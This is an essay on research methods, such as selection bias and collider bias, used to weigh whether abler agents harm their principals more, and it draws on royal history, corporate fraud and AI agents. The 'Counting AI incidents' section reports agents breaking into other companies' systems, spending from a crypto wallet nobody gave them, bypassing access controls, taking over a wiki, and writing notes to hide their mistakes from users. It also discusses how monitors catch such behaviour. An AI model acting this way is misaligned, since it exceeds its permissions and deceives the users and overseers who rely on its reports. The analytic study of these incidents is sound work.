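Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents were damaging workers' brains. It chose a workplace that followed all the safety rules instead of sampling at random. If workers there had brain damage, workers in careless workplaces probably did too. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the lyric "If I can make it there, I'll make it anywhere", because a theory that holds where conditions are least favorable should hold elsewhere. The reasoning also works in reverse when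 a theory fails in the place that suits it best, as one did in Luton.

A case like this carries weight because the result is surprising. Someone who thought solvents were harmless with decent precautions would have expected healthy workers at the model workplace, so damage there would count heavily against that view, while damage at a filthy plant would hardly count against it. Levy adds that the theory has to make fairly precise predictions, the researcher has to say in advance what would count for and against it, and the measurements have to be good. The test is most powerful when the main rival theory makes the opposite result very likely.

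Coppedge (2007), in *Case Studies Are for Intensive Testing and Theory Development, Not Extensive Testing*, doubts that politics offers any truly crucial cases. Political events have many causes, each of which only makes its effect more likely, so they don't repeat as reliably as a feather's fall in a vacuum tube. A minister, for example, might stay loyal because he was ill that year. Coppedge therefore thinks it is never safe to generalise from one or a few cases.

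It's also hard to know beforehand that a case is crucial. Flyvbjerg chose to study Aalborg because rational planning seemed stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. He reasoned that if planners lost to powerful interests there, they would lose everywhere. Halfway through, he found that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much stronger than its counterparts elsewhere, so a defeat for Aalborg's planners would be weak evidence about other cities. He had missed this because far less research existed on local power than on local planning.

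In a crucial case for the danger of able agents, the agent would be closely watched, easy to replace and have little to gain from treachery, but would still ruin the principal by doing something a less able agent could not have done. Armstrong's examples are close to the opposite. Edward V and Athitayawong were children new to the throne, and Edward's protector was an uncle of royal blood who stood to gain a kingdom. Almost anyone would expect trouble in such circumstances, whatever they think about capability. By Levy's reasoning, our confidence in a theory should rise only modestly when it passes a test it was expected to pass.

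Child kings with able protectors could be more useful to Hanson's side, since loyalty despite such temptation is more surprising. William Marshal became regent of England in 1216, when Henry III was nine and a French prince held London. Marshal defeated the invaders and died in 1219 with Henry still on the throne. He is a good counterexample to the claim that an able regent will always rob a helpless king. But he was about seventy and shared power with a representative of the pope, who was Henry's overlord, so perhaps betrayal was never very likely and the case, like Aalborg, looks less crucial.

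İnönü's loyalty has a similar weakness as evidence. Gehlbach notes that Atatürk was himself supremely competent, so someone who worries about agents far abler than their principals would not have expected his partnership with İnönü to fail.

So none of these cases qualifies. A better one may exist, but anyone who proposes it should first find out what else was unusual about it.

### Following the steps inside one case

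Process tracing is the close study of how one event led to another within a case. It can show how an outcome came about, which statistics often do not. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts the evidence into four kinds of test, which are easy to apply to the baker's shop.

Suppose profits fall and the baker suspects her manager of taking secret payments from his cousin, the flour merchant. If the manager has bought a new car, that is a "straw in the wind", which makes the suspicion slightly more plausible. Whether he had any say in who supplies the flour is a "hoop" test. If he had none, he is innocent of this charge, but having a say doesn't make him guilty. Bank records showing that the cousin paid him after every inflated bill would be a "smoking gun". They would prove his guilt, but their absence wouldn't prove his innocence, since the cousin may have used cash. A complete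 and reliable record of everything that passed between the two men would be "doubly decisive", because it would settle the question either way. Collier warns against treating these categories too rigidly, and a note added in 2019 recommends newer Bayesian methods, which treat the distinctions as matters of degree.

With enough clues of this kind, the baker can be very confident about what happened in her own shop. Coppedge calls this intensive testing, which checks many predictions of rival explanations against one case. To learn whether clever managers cheat more than others, she needs extensive testing, which checks the same prediction across many cases.

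Process tracing might reveal a step in this manager's cheating that needed unusual ability, such as a set of false accounts that fooled a good auditor. But to say how much worse his cleverness made the cheating, the baker has to judge what a duller manager would have done in the same job. He might have stolen less, or stolen just as much until someone caught him, or lost even more money by ordering the wrong flour. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* describes the method as combining existing generalisations with specific observations from the case. The generalisation the baker needs here is a large part of what people disagree about.

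Tracing the steps is still worthwhile because it suggests what to test next. If the false accounts worked only because nobody else in the shop could read them, losses may depend on whether anyone can check the agent's work. A researcher could test this by comparing shops that have a second bookkeeper with shops that don't. The comparison should leave out the baker's shop, since that case suggested the idea.

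### What Armstrong's examples do establish

The example of Armstrong's kings is more useful for showing what economists' models leave out. When a reader pressed him on how often advisers depose child rulers, he explained that he had chosen deposition as an example of an agency problem that economists seldom or never list. That point doesn't depend on a trend. If a model lets agents shirk and steal but never take over, a single takeover shows that the model is incomplete. The modest losses in such a model then don't tell us how large losses are when a takeover is possible.

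A commenter on Hanson's blog objected that the issue was whether the model was relevant, not a few counterexamples, because the standard literature assumes enforceable contracts. Hanson's reply about averages is correct but doesn't answer this objection. To the objection itself, he answered that plenty of the literature makes no such assumption.

Armstrong was right about contracts, at least in one branch of economics. Economists have long studied "relational contracts", which no court can perfectly enforce and which the parties keep mostly because each wants the relationship to continue. According to Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, that literature has always taken for granted who is the principal and who is the agent. Nobody can take that for granted in a dictatorship, because the agent may seize the ruler's place.

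In *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, the same three researchers model an agent who can try to become the principal. They explain that competent agents bring the ruler more income, but also pose a greater threat of a coup and have more reason to attempt one. A ruler too incompetent to expect to win a struggle for power may do best with no right-hand man, and Gehlbach gives Idi Amin of Uganda as an example. Others choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Molotov. Abler rulers, like Atatürk, can risk employing abler agents.

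One paper could also refute Hanson's statement that the agency literature had not found smarter agents to be more problematic, all else equal, because the statement is universal. Gehlbach credits Konstantin Sonin and Georgy Egorov with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies, which they were working on years before Hanson's post. If theoretical results count as findings, as they seem to in Hanson's own summary, his statement was too strong as applied to politics. But these models aren't empirical evidence. They show that able agents can be more dangerous under certain assumptions, and in the newer one the ruler also gains from the agent's ability.

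Armstrong overstated his case when he wrote that in cases like these, having a smarter agent was a disastrous move. His examples show that the agents did terrible harm, but not that less intelligent agents would have done less harm. Richard had custody of the boy and soldiers at his command, and a much duller uncle with the same advantages might have taken the crown.

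## Which cases get recorded?

Armstrong pointed readers who wanted more examples to Wikipedia's list of rulers deposed as children. One reader objected that this was obvious selection bias, the distortion that arises when cases enter a sample for reasons linked to the subject of study.

Cases can also drop out before anyone compiles a list, in ways that are harder to see. A principal has to hire the agent, someone has to find out what he did and write it down, and enough people have to survive to tell the story. Able and ordinary agents may pass each of these steps at different rates.

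### Choosing cases by how they ended

Political scientists who want to explain revolutions or fast economic growth often study the countries that have had them. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) showed how badly this can mislead them.

Many scholars concluded that repressing workers helped growth because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept organised labour under control. Slow-growing countries, which these scholars hadn't studied, had repressed their workers just as often. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (banned or state-run unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia but 7% across the developing world, where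 the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

Researchers who picked East Asia because they knew it well got much the same sample as if they had deliberately chosen fast-growing economies, since growth there averaged 5.2% a year, against 1.0% in Africa. Similarly, if ministers become famous by seizing thrones, examples taken from the most famous ministers in history will overrepresent usurpers.

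Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's theory, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military pressure sets off revolutions in countries with a certain class structure. Several Latin American countries had that structure, and Geddes found eight cases in which one of them lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory. A revolution followed within twenty years in only one case, Bolivia. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any such defeat. Geddes did not regard this as a final refutation, because the countries were not a random sample and defeat in war is a crude measure of foreign pressure.

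Armstrong's claim needs the same kind of test, on all young rulers with regents, whether or not the regents were able, including rulers who grew up and ruled in peace. A list of brilliant, loyal ministers has the same defect as a list of usurpers if the compiler chose the ministers for their loyalty.

Geddes still thought cases chosen by outcome were ideal for working out how something happens and suggesting possible causes. Comparing them can also help explain why they differ. For example, Armstrong's list might help show why Richard III probably had his king killed while Cixi kept her emperor under house arrest.

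### What chroniclers write down

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 clever agents betray their principals, and so do 100 out of 1,000 ordinary agents. Chroniclers record half of the clever agents' betrayals, because they make better stories, but only a tenth of the ordinary agents'. A later reader will find 50 clever traitors and 10 ordinary ones, and may conclude that clever agents are five times as likely to betray their principals.

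Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. Concern for reputation seemed to give most people little reason to speak up, but it did motivate journalists in large cases. So if cleverer managers commit larger frauds, perhaps only because they hold bigger jobs, newspaper readers may be more likely to hear about their frauds.

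Fame also distorts the record of loyal agents. İnönü's service to Atatürk is well known, but few people write about a mediocre steward who kept honest accounts for thirty years. Suppose the chroniclers also record 20% of the loyal clever agents and 1% of the loyal ordinary ones.

| | Clever agents | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| Traitors | 100 | 100 |
| Traitors in the record | 50 | 10 |
| Loyal agents | 900 | 900 |
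| Loyal agents in the record | 180 | 9 |
| Betrayal rate, true | 10% | 10% |
| Betrayal rate, from the record | 22% | 53% |

Someone who counts the traitors in these books will now think that clever agents are less loyal, while someone who calculates the share of agents in the same books who were traitors will think that they are much more loyal. Both are wrong, because cleverness made no difference to loyalty. Adding loyal agents to the sample, as Hanson's appeal to human experience may do, helps only if they were as likely to be included as the traitors.

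### Who gets caught

Now suppose that 20% of clever agents betray their principals, compared with 10% of ordinary agents, but principals catch only a quarter of the clever traitors and three quarters of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 agents of each kind, principals catch 50 of the 200 clever traitors and 75 of the 100 ordinary ones, so the clever agents look safer.

In general, the ratio in the record equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the chances of being recorded. Here that is 2 × 1/3, or 2/3. If the chroniclers from the last example then record half of the known clever betrayals and a tenth of the others, the ratio becomes 2 × 1/3 × 5, or about 3.3. The first filter lowers the ratio and the second raises it, so we need the numbers to tell which effect is larger.

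Undetected traitors also pass for loyal agents. In this example, 150 of the clever agents with clean records are traitors, compared with 25 of the ordinary ones, which is a reason to doubt stories of able agents who served well. But if every such story is dismissed because able agents hide their crimes better, the claim can't be tested without an estimate of how much misconduct goes undetected.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to make one. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. The scandal destroyed Andersen, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for fraud. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when share prices fall, were also looking for the next Enron among Andersen's former clients.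 Managers at these companies had not foreseen this scrutiny, so they couldn't have behaved better in anticipation.

The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and were exposed by the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. If *f* is the true rate of fraud and *d* is the share that is normally exposed, the recorded rate is *f* at the former Andersen clients and *df* elsewhere. The researchers could therefore estimate *d* without knowing *f*, by dividing the second rate by the first.

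The comparison covers 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. Calculations from the published figures give 7 cases of fraud uncovered by auditors in the first group (2.0%) and 14 in the second (0.6%), so *d* is 0.29. Corrections to company accounts that went beyond clerical errors numbered 51 in the first group and 117 in the second, so *d* is 0.34. Two broader measures, based on regulators' enforcement actions and shareholders' lawsuits, gave *d* values of 0.52 and 0.47.

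Dyck and his colleagues relied most on the first two measures, because new auditors were best placed to find those kinds of misconduct. From these two measures together, they estimated that only about 33% of corporate fraud comes to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies is fairly well supported. They were not significantly more suspect on any of eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct from 1998 to 2000, after adjustment for differences such as size and industry. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups had similar rates of newly discovered fraud. The assumption that all fraud at the former Andersen clients was exposed is less plausible. If some stayed hidden, fewer than a third of frauds normally come to light.

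In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimated true figure of about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. (These are alleged frauds, since companies almost always settle such cases before a verdict.) The known cases are also unusually costly. The estimated damage is 25% of a company's share value for a detected fraud and 11% for an undetected one, though the 25% is the fall in value when the fraud comes out. Someone who knew only about the detected cases would think fraud was rarer and more costly per case than it is.

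The study doesn't compare able managers with less able ones, and its overall figure of one third can't correct such a comparison, because that would take a separate catch rate for each group. Multiplying both 50 and 75 by three keeps their ratio the same, so clever agents look just as safe as before.

Company size shows how much separate detection rates can matter. In the ordinary record, shareholders sued large companies for fraud about four times as often as small ones (2% against 0.5%). Among former Andersen clients, the rates work out at about 4.2% and 1.7%, a ratio of only about 2.5. Lawyers have less to gain from suing small companies, so more of those companies' frauds go unnoticed. A researcher with a good measure of managers' ability could compare clever and ordinary managers in the same way at former Andersen clients, where most frauds probably came out. However, seven auditor-detected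 cases would be too few to show much.

### Who gets hired

Suppose 400 people apply for jobs as managers: 100 who are able and honest, 100 who are able and dishonest, 100 who are less able and honest, and 100 who are less able and dishonest. Among the applicants, ability and honesty are unrelated. Employers overlook one fault but not two, so they reject only the last group. They hire 200 able managers, half of whom are dishonest, and 100 less able managers, all of whom are honest.

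Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's paradox. It can arise even when employers misjudge some candidates. If they mistakenly hired half of the last group, a third of the less able managers would be dishonest, still a smaller share than among the able ones.

The pattern among the employees is real, so an employer who audits her able managers first will catch more thieves. But she would be wrong to conclude that ability made them dishonest, or that turning away able applicants would give her a more honest workforce. This matters for any study that measures intelligence and misconduct only among people who already have jobs, including some of the studies in the meta-analysis discussed later.

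A different hiring rule can reverse the bias. A ruler who fears coups by able agents, as in the models by Gehlbach and his colleagues, might accept dishonest agents of modest ability but reject those who are both able and dishonest. Applied to the same 400 people, that rule leaves 100 able agents, all honest, and 200 less able ones, half of them dishonest. Historians would find plenty of able and loyal ministers, but their loyalty would be evidence that the ruler had screened them well. It would give little reassurance to a principal who can't screen able agents.

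A reversal of this kind seems to have happened after Andersen's collapse. Dyck and colleagues recount that in 2007 Krishnan and co-authors examined how often the four largest remaining audit firms warned that a client might go out of business. Among large companies, 5.6% of former Andersen clients received a warning, against 2.3% of other companies. Among small companies, 6.2% of former Andersen clients received one, against 14.5% of the others. The likely reason is that the big auditors accepted nearly all of Andersen's large clients but only the best of the small ones. When Dyck and colleagues included small companies regardless of which auditor they ended up with, misconduct again came to light more often among the former Andersen clients. This supports the explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because they counted misconduct rather than warnings.

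### Who is left

A survey of the shopkeepers in the baker's town about their managers will miss any shopkeeper whose manager ruined her, because she no longer has a shop. This is survivorship bias, and it makes the agents who do the most damage when they fail look better than they are.

In the earlier example of two agents, the strong one caused a loss of 5,000 in one case out of 10,000. If a loss of that size bankrupts the principal, the surviving principals will report an average loss of 0.25 from strong agents, when the true figure is 0.75. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because a survey of a million survivors would still give 0.25.

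Survivorship bias affects Armstrong's evidence from royal history less, because a murdered king attracts more attention than one who dies in bed. That extra attention is the greater threat to Armstrong's evidence. Survivorship is more of a threat to Hanson's, because everyday impressions of clever employees come mostly from people who are still in business.

Dismissals also change which agents are left to study. Suppose that principals dismiss every traitor they catch in the example where clever agents betray twice as often. An unusually thorough auditor who then examined everyone still employed would find 150 traitors among 950 clever agents (16%) and 25 among 925 ordinary ones (2.7%). Both rates are lower than at the start, but the rate for ordinary agents has fallen much further. Clever agents therefore appear safer in the list of dismissals and nearly six times as likely to be traitors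 in the audit, when the true ratio is two.

Even the Andersen study covers only former clients that survived at least a year afterwards, so it leaves out any company that fraud destroyed sooner.

The date on which a story ends can also make an agent look loyal. Geddes describes a similar problem in the economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile. Hirschman suggested that rival groups would eventually learn that pushing up prices and wages was futile. His study ended in 1961, when inflation had fallen from 33% to about 10% in two years, but later figures showed no sign that the groups had learned this. William Marshal died while Henry III was still a boy, so his story ends without his ever having to hand power over to a grown king. An account of Richard III that stopped in May 1483 would describe a lawful protector whose nephew was about to be crowned.

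### Counting AI incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then set up a public page for cases in which its models ignored instructions or did things nobody had authorised. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and spent money from the wallet to complete a task. Another model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

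OpenAI chooses cases partly for their novelty. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This makes sense if the aim is to help other developers, but a familiar failure may never be recorded, however often it happens. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company had earlier kept quiet about agents that took over a dormant German wiki, partly because the behaviour resembled something it had already reported. Abler models are probably more likely to find new ways of misbehaving, so they could account for more of the recorded cases without misbehaving more often.

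Slow detection has the opposite effect. The four cases OpenAI added in October all dated from June, but the company did not learn of three until August or September. Incidents involving the newest and ablest models have had the least time to surface, so these models will tend to look better than they are. Forlini also reports that OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations. That should raise the number of known incidents even if the models stay the same, as closer scrutiny did at Andersen's former clients.

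The total also depends on the pace of publication. In late September the page listed only nine cases, according to Playtech's Romanian article *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*. About three weeks later it listed 19, but most of those incidents had happened in May or June.

It isn't clear what counts as one incident. One OpenAI report covers 27 occasions on which a model inserted unauthorised instructions into its own working notes. The company calls the German episode "the wiki incident", but the outside researchers who exposed it found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

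Collecting incidents from several companies does not remove these problems. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Twenty-one come from recent reports that Anthropic, another AI developer, published about its models. Thirteen of these involved Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the three models covered, seven involved Claude Opus 4.7 and one involved Claude Opus 4.6. The differences may reflect how much Anthropic wrote about each model, because the catalogue includes whatever public documents described in enough detail. For the same reason, although only three cases came from an OpenAI blog post, this is not good evidence that Anthropic's agents are seven times as bad. Another 18 cases came from the compilers' own tests, where they found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting.

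Like the single cases discussed earlier, these reports can show that something is possible and how it happened. If the reports are accurate, they also give a minimum number of incidents. But we can't tell whether the behaviour is common, or becoming more common, without knowing how many tasks the models were given. Suppose an older model has 4 known incidents in a million tasks and an abler one has 12 in ten million. The count has tripled, but the rate per task has fallen by 70%. OpenAI says that its reports are not evidence of how often its models misbehave.

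Rates do exist for some behaviour. One of OpenAI's reports, which would be a single entry in a list of incidents, concerned models that wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes from the user. According to another Romanian report, Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, monitors detected this in 2.15% of the working summaries they checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for its abler successor, GPT-6 Astra.

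These rates count only detected behaviour. If the true rate were the same for both models, the monitors would have to be eight times worse at catching Astra than Sol to produce this fall. That would be a large difference, but the two figures alone can't rule it out. The models may also have been doing different work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that changes in users and tasks complicate comparisons between models, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour.

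One remedy the company describes is to have different models continue the same real conversations from the same points. Every model then has the same number of opportunities to misbehave, on the same tasks. But another program has to simulate the tools the model would normally use, and abler models are better at detecting flaws in the simulation.

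## Do abler agents cost more because they are given more power?

A dishonest finance director can steal far more than a dishonest cashier, and most companies look for abler people when they hire a finance director. So even a complete record of who stole what could show able people causing the biggest losses simply because their jobs gave them the most power.

Jobs differ in authority, meaning the decisions, money, people and systems that the principal lets the agent control. They also differ in leverage, meaning how much value each decision affects. Someone who chooses flour for a chain of 500 bakeries makes the same kind of decision as the retired baker's manager, but a bad choice costs about 500 times as much.

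### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) is a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, in which people enriched themselves by misusing their organisation's resources. The median loss rose with the perpetrator's education, and more steeply with rank.

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss |
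|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 18% | $55,000 | $795,000 |
| Some university | 20% | $100,000 | $675,000 |
| University degree | 47% | $145,000 | $1,738,000 |
| Postgraduate degree | 15% | $234,000 | $2,888,000 |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | $890,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | $1,183,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | $4,198,000 |

The median fraud by a postgraduate cost the employer about four times as much as the median fraud by someone who left education after high school. The median fraud by an owner or executive cost more than nine times as much as one by an ordinary employee. Owners' and executives' frauds also lasted longer, with a median of 23 months against 8. Dividing the median loss by the median duration is crude, but it gives about $21,000 a month for owners and executives and $6,000 for employees, so the extra time explains only part of the gap.

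ACFE suggests that better-educated fraudsters probably had access to "more-complex roles, responsibilities, or organizational resources," and does not conclude that education itself makes people costlier thieves. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing people with different education at the same rank. The chapter on perpetrators makes this comparison for gender but not for education. Overall, the median fraud by a man cost 39% more than the median fraud by a woman. The difference was only 10% among ordinary employees, but among owners and executives the men's median was two and a half times the women's. Rank therefore explains some of the gender gap but leaves a large part of it unexplained at the top. The published tables don't show whether the same is true of education.

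An older study, *Thieves from within*, did examine these factors together, using a survey that ACFE ran in Canada in 2006. Rank, gender, education and the presence of accomplices each seemed to affect losses when examined separately, but only rank and accomplices remained statistically significant in a regression that included all four. This supports ACFE's explanation, although education could still have had an effect too small for the survey to detect.

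The way cases entered the 2026 study also matters. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the single largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, and most had investigated more than five in the past two years. A clerk's fraud got in only if it cost more than every manager's and executive's fraud that the same examiner had handled. The clerks in the sample are therefore unusually expensive ones, and the true gap between ranks is probably wider. (Frauds that nobody detected are missing altogether.)

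Other features of the data, by contrast, make the gap look larger. When someone had falsified a company's accounts, ACFE counted the size of the misstatement as the loss, even though the company may have lost much less. The median for these cases was $1 million, and they made up 20% of cases in executive and upper management departments but only 2% in customer service. ACFE also puts owners in the same category as executives, although an owner is not an ordinary agent.

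The biggest limitation is that the study has no count of honest staff. It measures the losses from frauds that examiners investigated, while an employer wants to know the expected loss from hiring someone. If 1 in 100 postgraduates and 1 in 20 people who left education after high school commit fraud, the mean losses in the table give an expected loss of about $29,000 for a postgraduate and $40,000 for someone who stopped at high school. If both groups commit fraud equally often, the postgraduate costs 3.6 times as much. More than 60% of the perpetrators had degrees, but that doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because the share of graduates among all the staff who could have committed fraud is unknown.

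Education is also a rough measure of capability. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, studied Swedish chief executives using records of their height and of the ability tests they took at 18 for military service. Adding these traits to the analysis of pay shrank the apparent effect of education by a third on average. So education partly stands in for ability, but much of its link with pay seems to come from something the tests didn't measure.

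### How a comparison can reverse

Differences in rank can exaggerate the cost of able agents, or even make them look costlier than other agents when they lose less at every rank. In this invented example, able agents lose a fifth less than others in the same post.

| | Able agents | Less able agents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a junior post | 40 | 50 |
| Loss in a senior post | 400 | 500 |
| Share in senior posts | 60% | 10% |
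| Mean loss | 256 | 95 |

The mean for the able agents is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 400 = 256, and for the others it is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 500 = 95. Someone who saw only the bottom row would think that able agents cost their principals almost three times as much, although they cost less in each kind of post. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A small difference in promotion can produce it. If 10% of the less able agents are in senior posts, the able ones have the higher mean once more than about 15% of them are.

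One way to correct for this is to calculate each group's average loss as if both held the same mix of posts. If there are 100 agents of each kind, 70 of the 200 hold senior posts, or 35%. With 35% of each group in senior posts, the able agents would lose 166 on average and the others 207.5, so the able agents would again lose a fifth less.

The firm loses 35,100 in total, 25,600 from the able agents and 9,500 from the rest. Now suppose its directors, alarmed by the two means, reverse their policy, so that 60 of the less able agents hold senior posts and only 10 of the able ones do. The mean loss falls to 76 for able agents and rises to 320 for the others. Able agents now look four times as safe as the others, but the firm's total loss has risen to 39,600.

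### When authority is part of the effect

People who worry about able agents can fairly reply to this example that the able agents are in senior posts because they are able. If ability reliably brings promotion, a clever recruit and a duller one won't stay in the same post, so it doesn't help a principal to know that the clever one would have lost less if they had. Authority is then a mediator, a step on the causal path from ability to loss.

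Holding a mediator fixed can remove the effect a study is meant to measure. Alcohol causes car crashes largely by slowing drivers' reactions. A researcher who compared drunk drivers only with sober drivers whose reactions were just as fast might conclude that drinking before driving is fairly safe.

The total effect of ability includes everything that follows from it, promotion among the rest. The direct effect is what ability does while the post stays the same. In the example, the direct effect is −10 in a junior post and −100 in a senior one. To find how much of the total comes from promotion, imagine able agents who get senior posts only as often as less able ones do, 10% of the time. They would lose 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 400 = 76 on average. The difference between the groups then splits into two parts:

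256 − 95 = (76 − 95) + (256 − 76) = −19 + 180 = 161

Ability by itself lowers the loss by 19, but the promotions it brings raise the loss by 180, so the total effect is an increase of 161. Both sides can therefore be right about whether ability raises or lowers losses for the same agents, depending on whether they count the effect of promotions.

The figure a principal needs depends on her decision. Whoever the retired baker hires will run her one shop, so she needs the direct effect for that post. A family that hires a bright young adviser and knows it will end up trusting the adviser with everything needs the total effect, as well as what the adviser will earn for the family in the meantime. A board deciding whether to promote an able manager it already employs needs the effect of authority on someone of her ability. In the example, that effect is an extra loss of 360, which the board would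 weigh against the extra value she would create.

An employer planning a whole workforce can be misled by the total effect for one person. The firm above has 70 senior posts to fill however able its staff are, just as England in 1483 was going to have a protector whether or not Richard was clever. If the firm replaced all its less able staff with able ones and kept the same posts, its total loss would fall from 35,100 to 33,200, despite the total effect of +161 per person, because promoting people doesn't create senior posts. If it responded to its abler staff by opening more senior posts, until 60% of all 200 agents held one, the total loss would rise to 51,200. So it matters a great deal whether ability increases the amount of authority that principals hand over or only affects who receives it.

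The total effect must also be caused by ability. If rich families buy their children both a good education and a place on the board, family wealth is a confounder. Authority can be a confounder too. When a company pays for its executives to take business degrees, rank causes education, so the analysis should hold rank fixed.

But comparing people of the same rank can introduce the collider bias that the last section described in hiring. If a firm promotes able people without checking their honesty, but promotes less able people only after years of proven honesty, its able senior staff will cause larger losses on average than their less able peers, even if ability has no effect on losses. Controlling for rank in a regression, as in *Thieves from within*, can cause this bias and does not remove it.

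### Does ability bring authority?

Economists have a simple argument for expecting abler agents to get more power. Gabaix and Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) assumes that a chief executive's talent raises a company's value by a certain percentage, so the same talent is worth more in a larger company. The total gain is greatest when the better of two candidates runs the larger of two companies. In a competitive market, the ablest executives therefore end up at the largest firms.

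Gabaix and Landier fitted the model to American data and found that top executives hardly differ in talent. Replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%. At a company worth $100 billion, that is still $16 million, and the best executive earns over 500% more than the 250th. The harm from an executive's faults also grows with the size of the company. An executive who wastes 0.1% of a company's value costs shareholders $1 million at a $1 billion company and $100 million at a $100 billion company. Gabaix and Landier don't draw this conclusion about faults, since their model leaves out incentive problems.

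Gabaix and Landier's model also implies that if a company has to pay an executive a lot because its rivals would offer the same, the pay is part of the cost of hiring the executive, not agency rent. They found that the sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 matched a sixfold rise in the market value of large companies. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat checked the idea against later years. Firm value fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 while pay fell by 28%, and both rose by about a fifth over the next two years. Other economists think executives exploit weak boards, and Gabaix and Landier accept that this happens, especially where pay is extreme.

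None of this measures ability directly. Adams and colleagues could measure it directly because nearly every Swedish man of the relevant generations had taken the military tests.

Adams and colleagues studied 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. Abler men tended to run larger firms, but their traits explained little of the difference in firm size. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, height and personal qualities such as persistence. Ability seems to help people reach the top, though most able people don't get there. More than 100 times as many managers had a better combination of these traits but didn't get such a job in those seven years.

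Swedish politics shows a similar pattern. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found that average ability rose at each step from unelected candidates to local councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Politicians were also abler than their siblings, so family background can't be the whole explanation. But Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, so members of parliament were abler than mayors on average but not clearly more powerful.

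Fear of agency problems can weaken the link or reverse it. In *Risk and the CEO Market*, Edmans and Gabaix added agency problems to a model of the market for executives and found that riskier firms choose less talented executives. If those firms also suffer larger agency losses, a comparison across firms will make able executives look safer than they are. The weak dictators in Gehlbach's account, who do without a capable right-hand man, would distort the comparison in the same direction.

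### How much freedom do people give AI agents?

The people who build and use an AI agent can decide how much to let it do, whereas an executive can refuse a job that comes with too little power. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. It describes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An agent could also run all day without supervision and still have almost no opportunity to do harm, if it can use only a calculator.

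Researchers have begun to measure how much power people actually give AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they had partly replaced approving actions in advance with interrupting the agent as it worked. The rise in sessions without approval may be exaggerated, because people who had bad experiences with the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

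The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 before falling somewhat. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth, whereas capability alone should have produced a jump whenever a new model came out. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. This is reasonable evidence that users don't automatically give abler agents more authority. Capability may still have mattered, since users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

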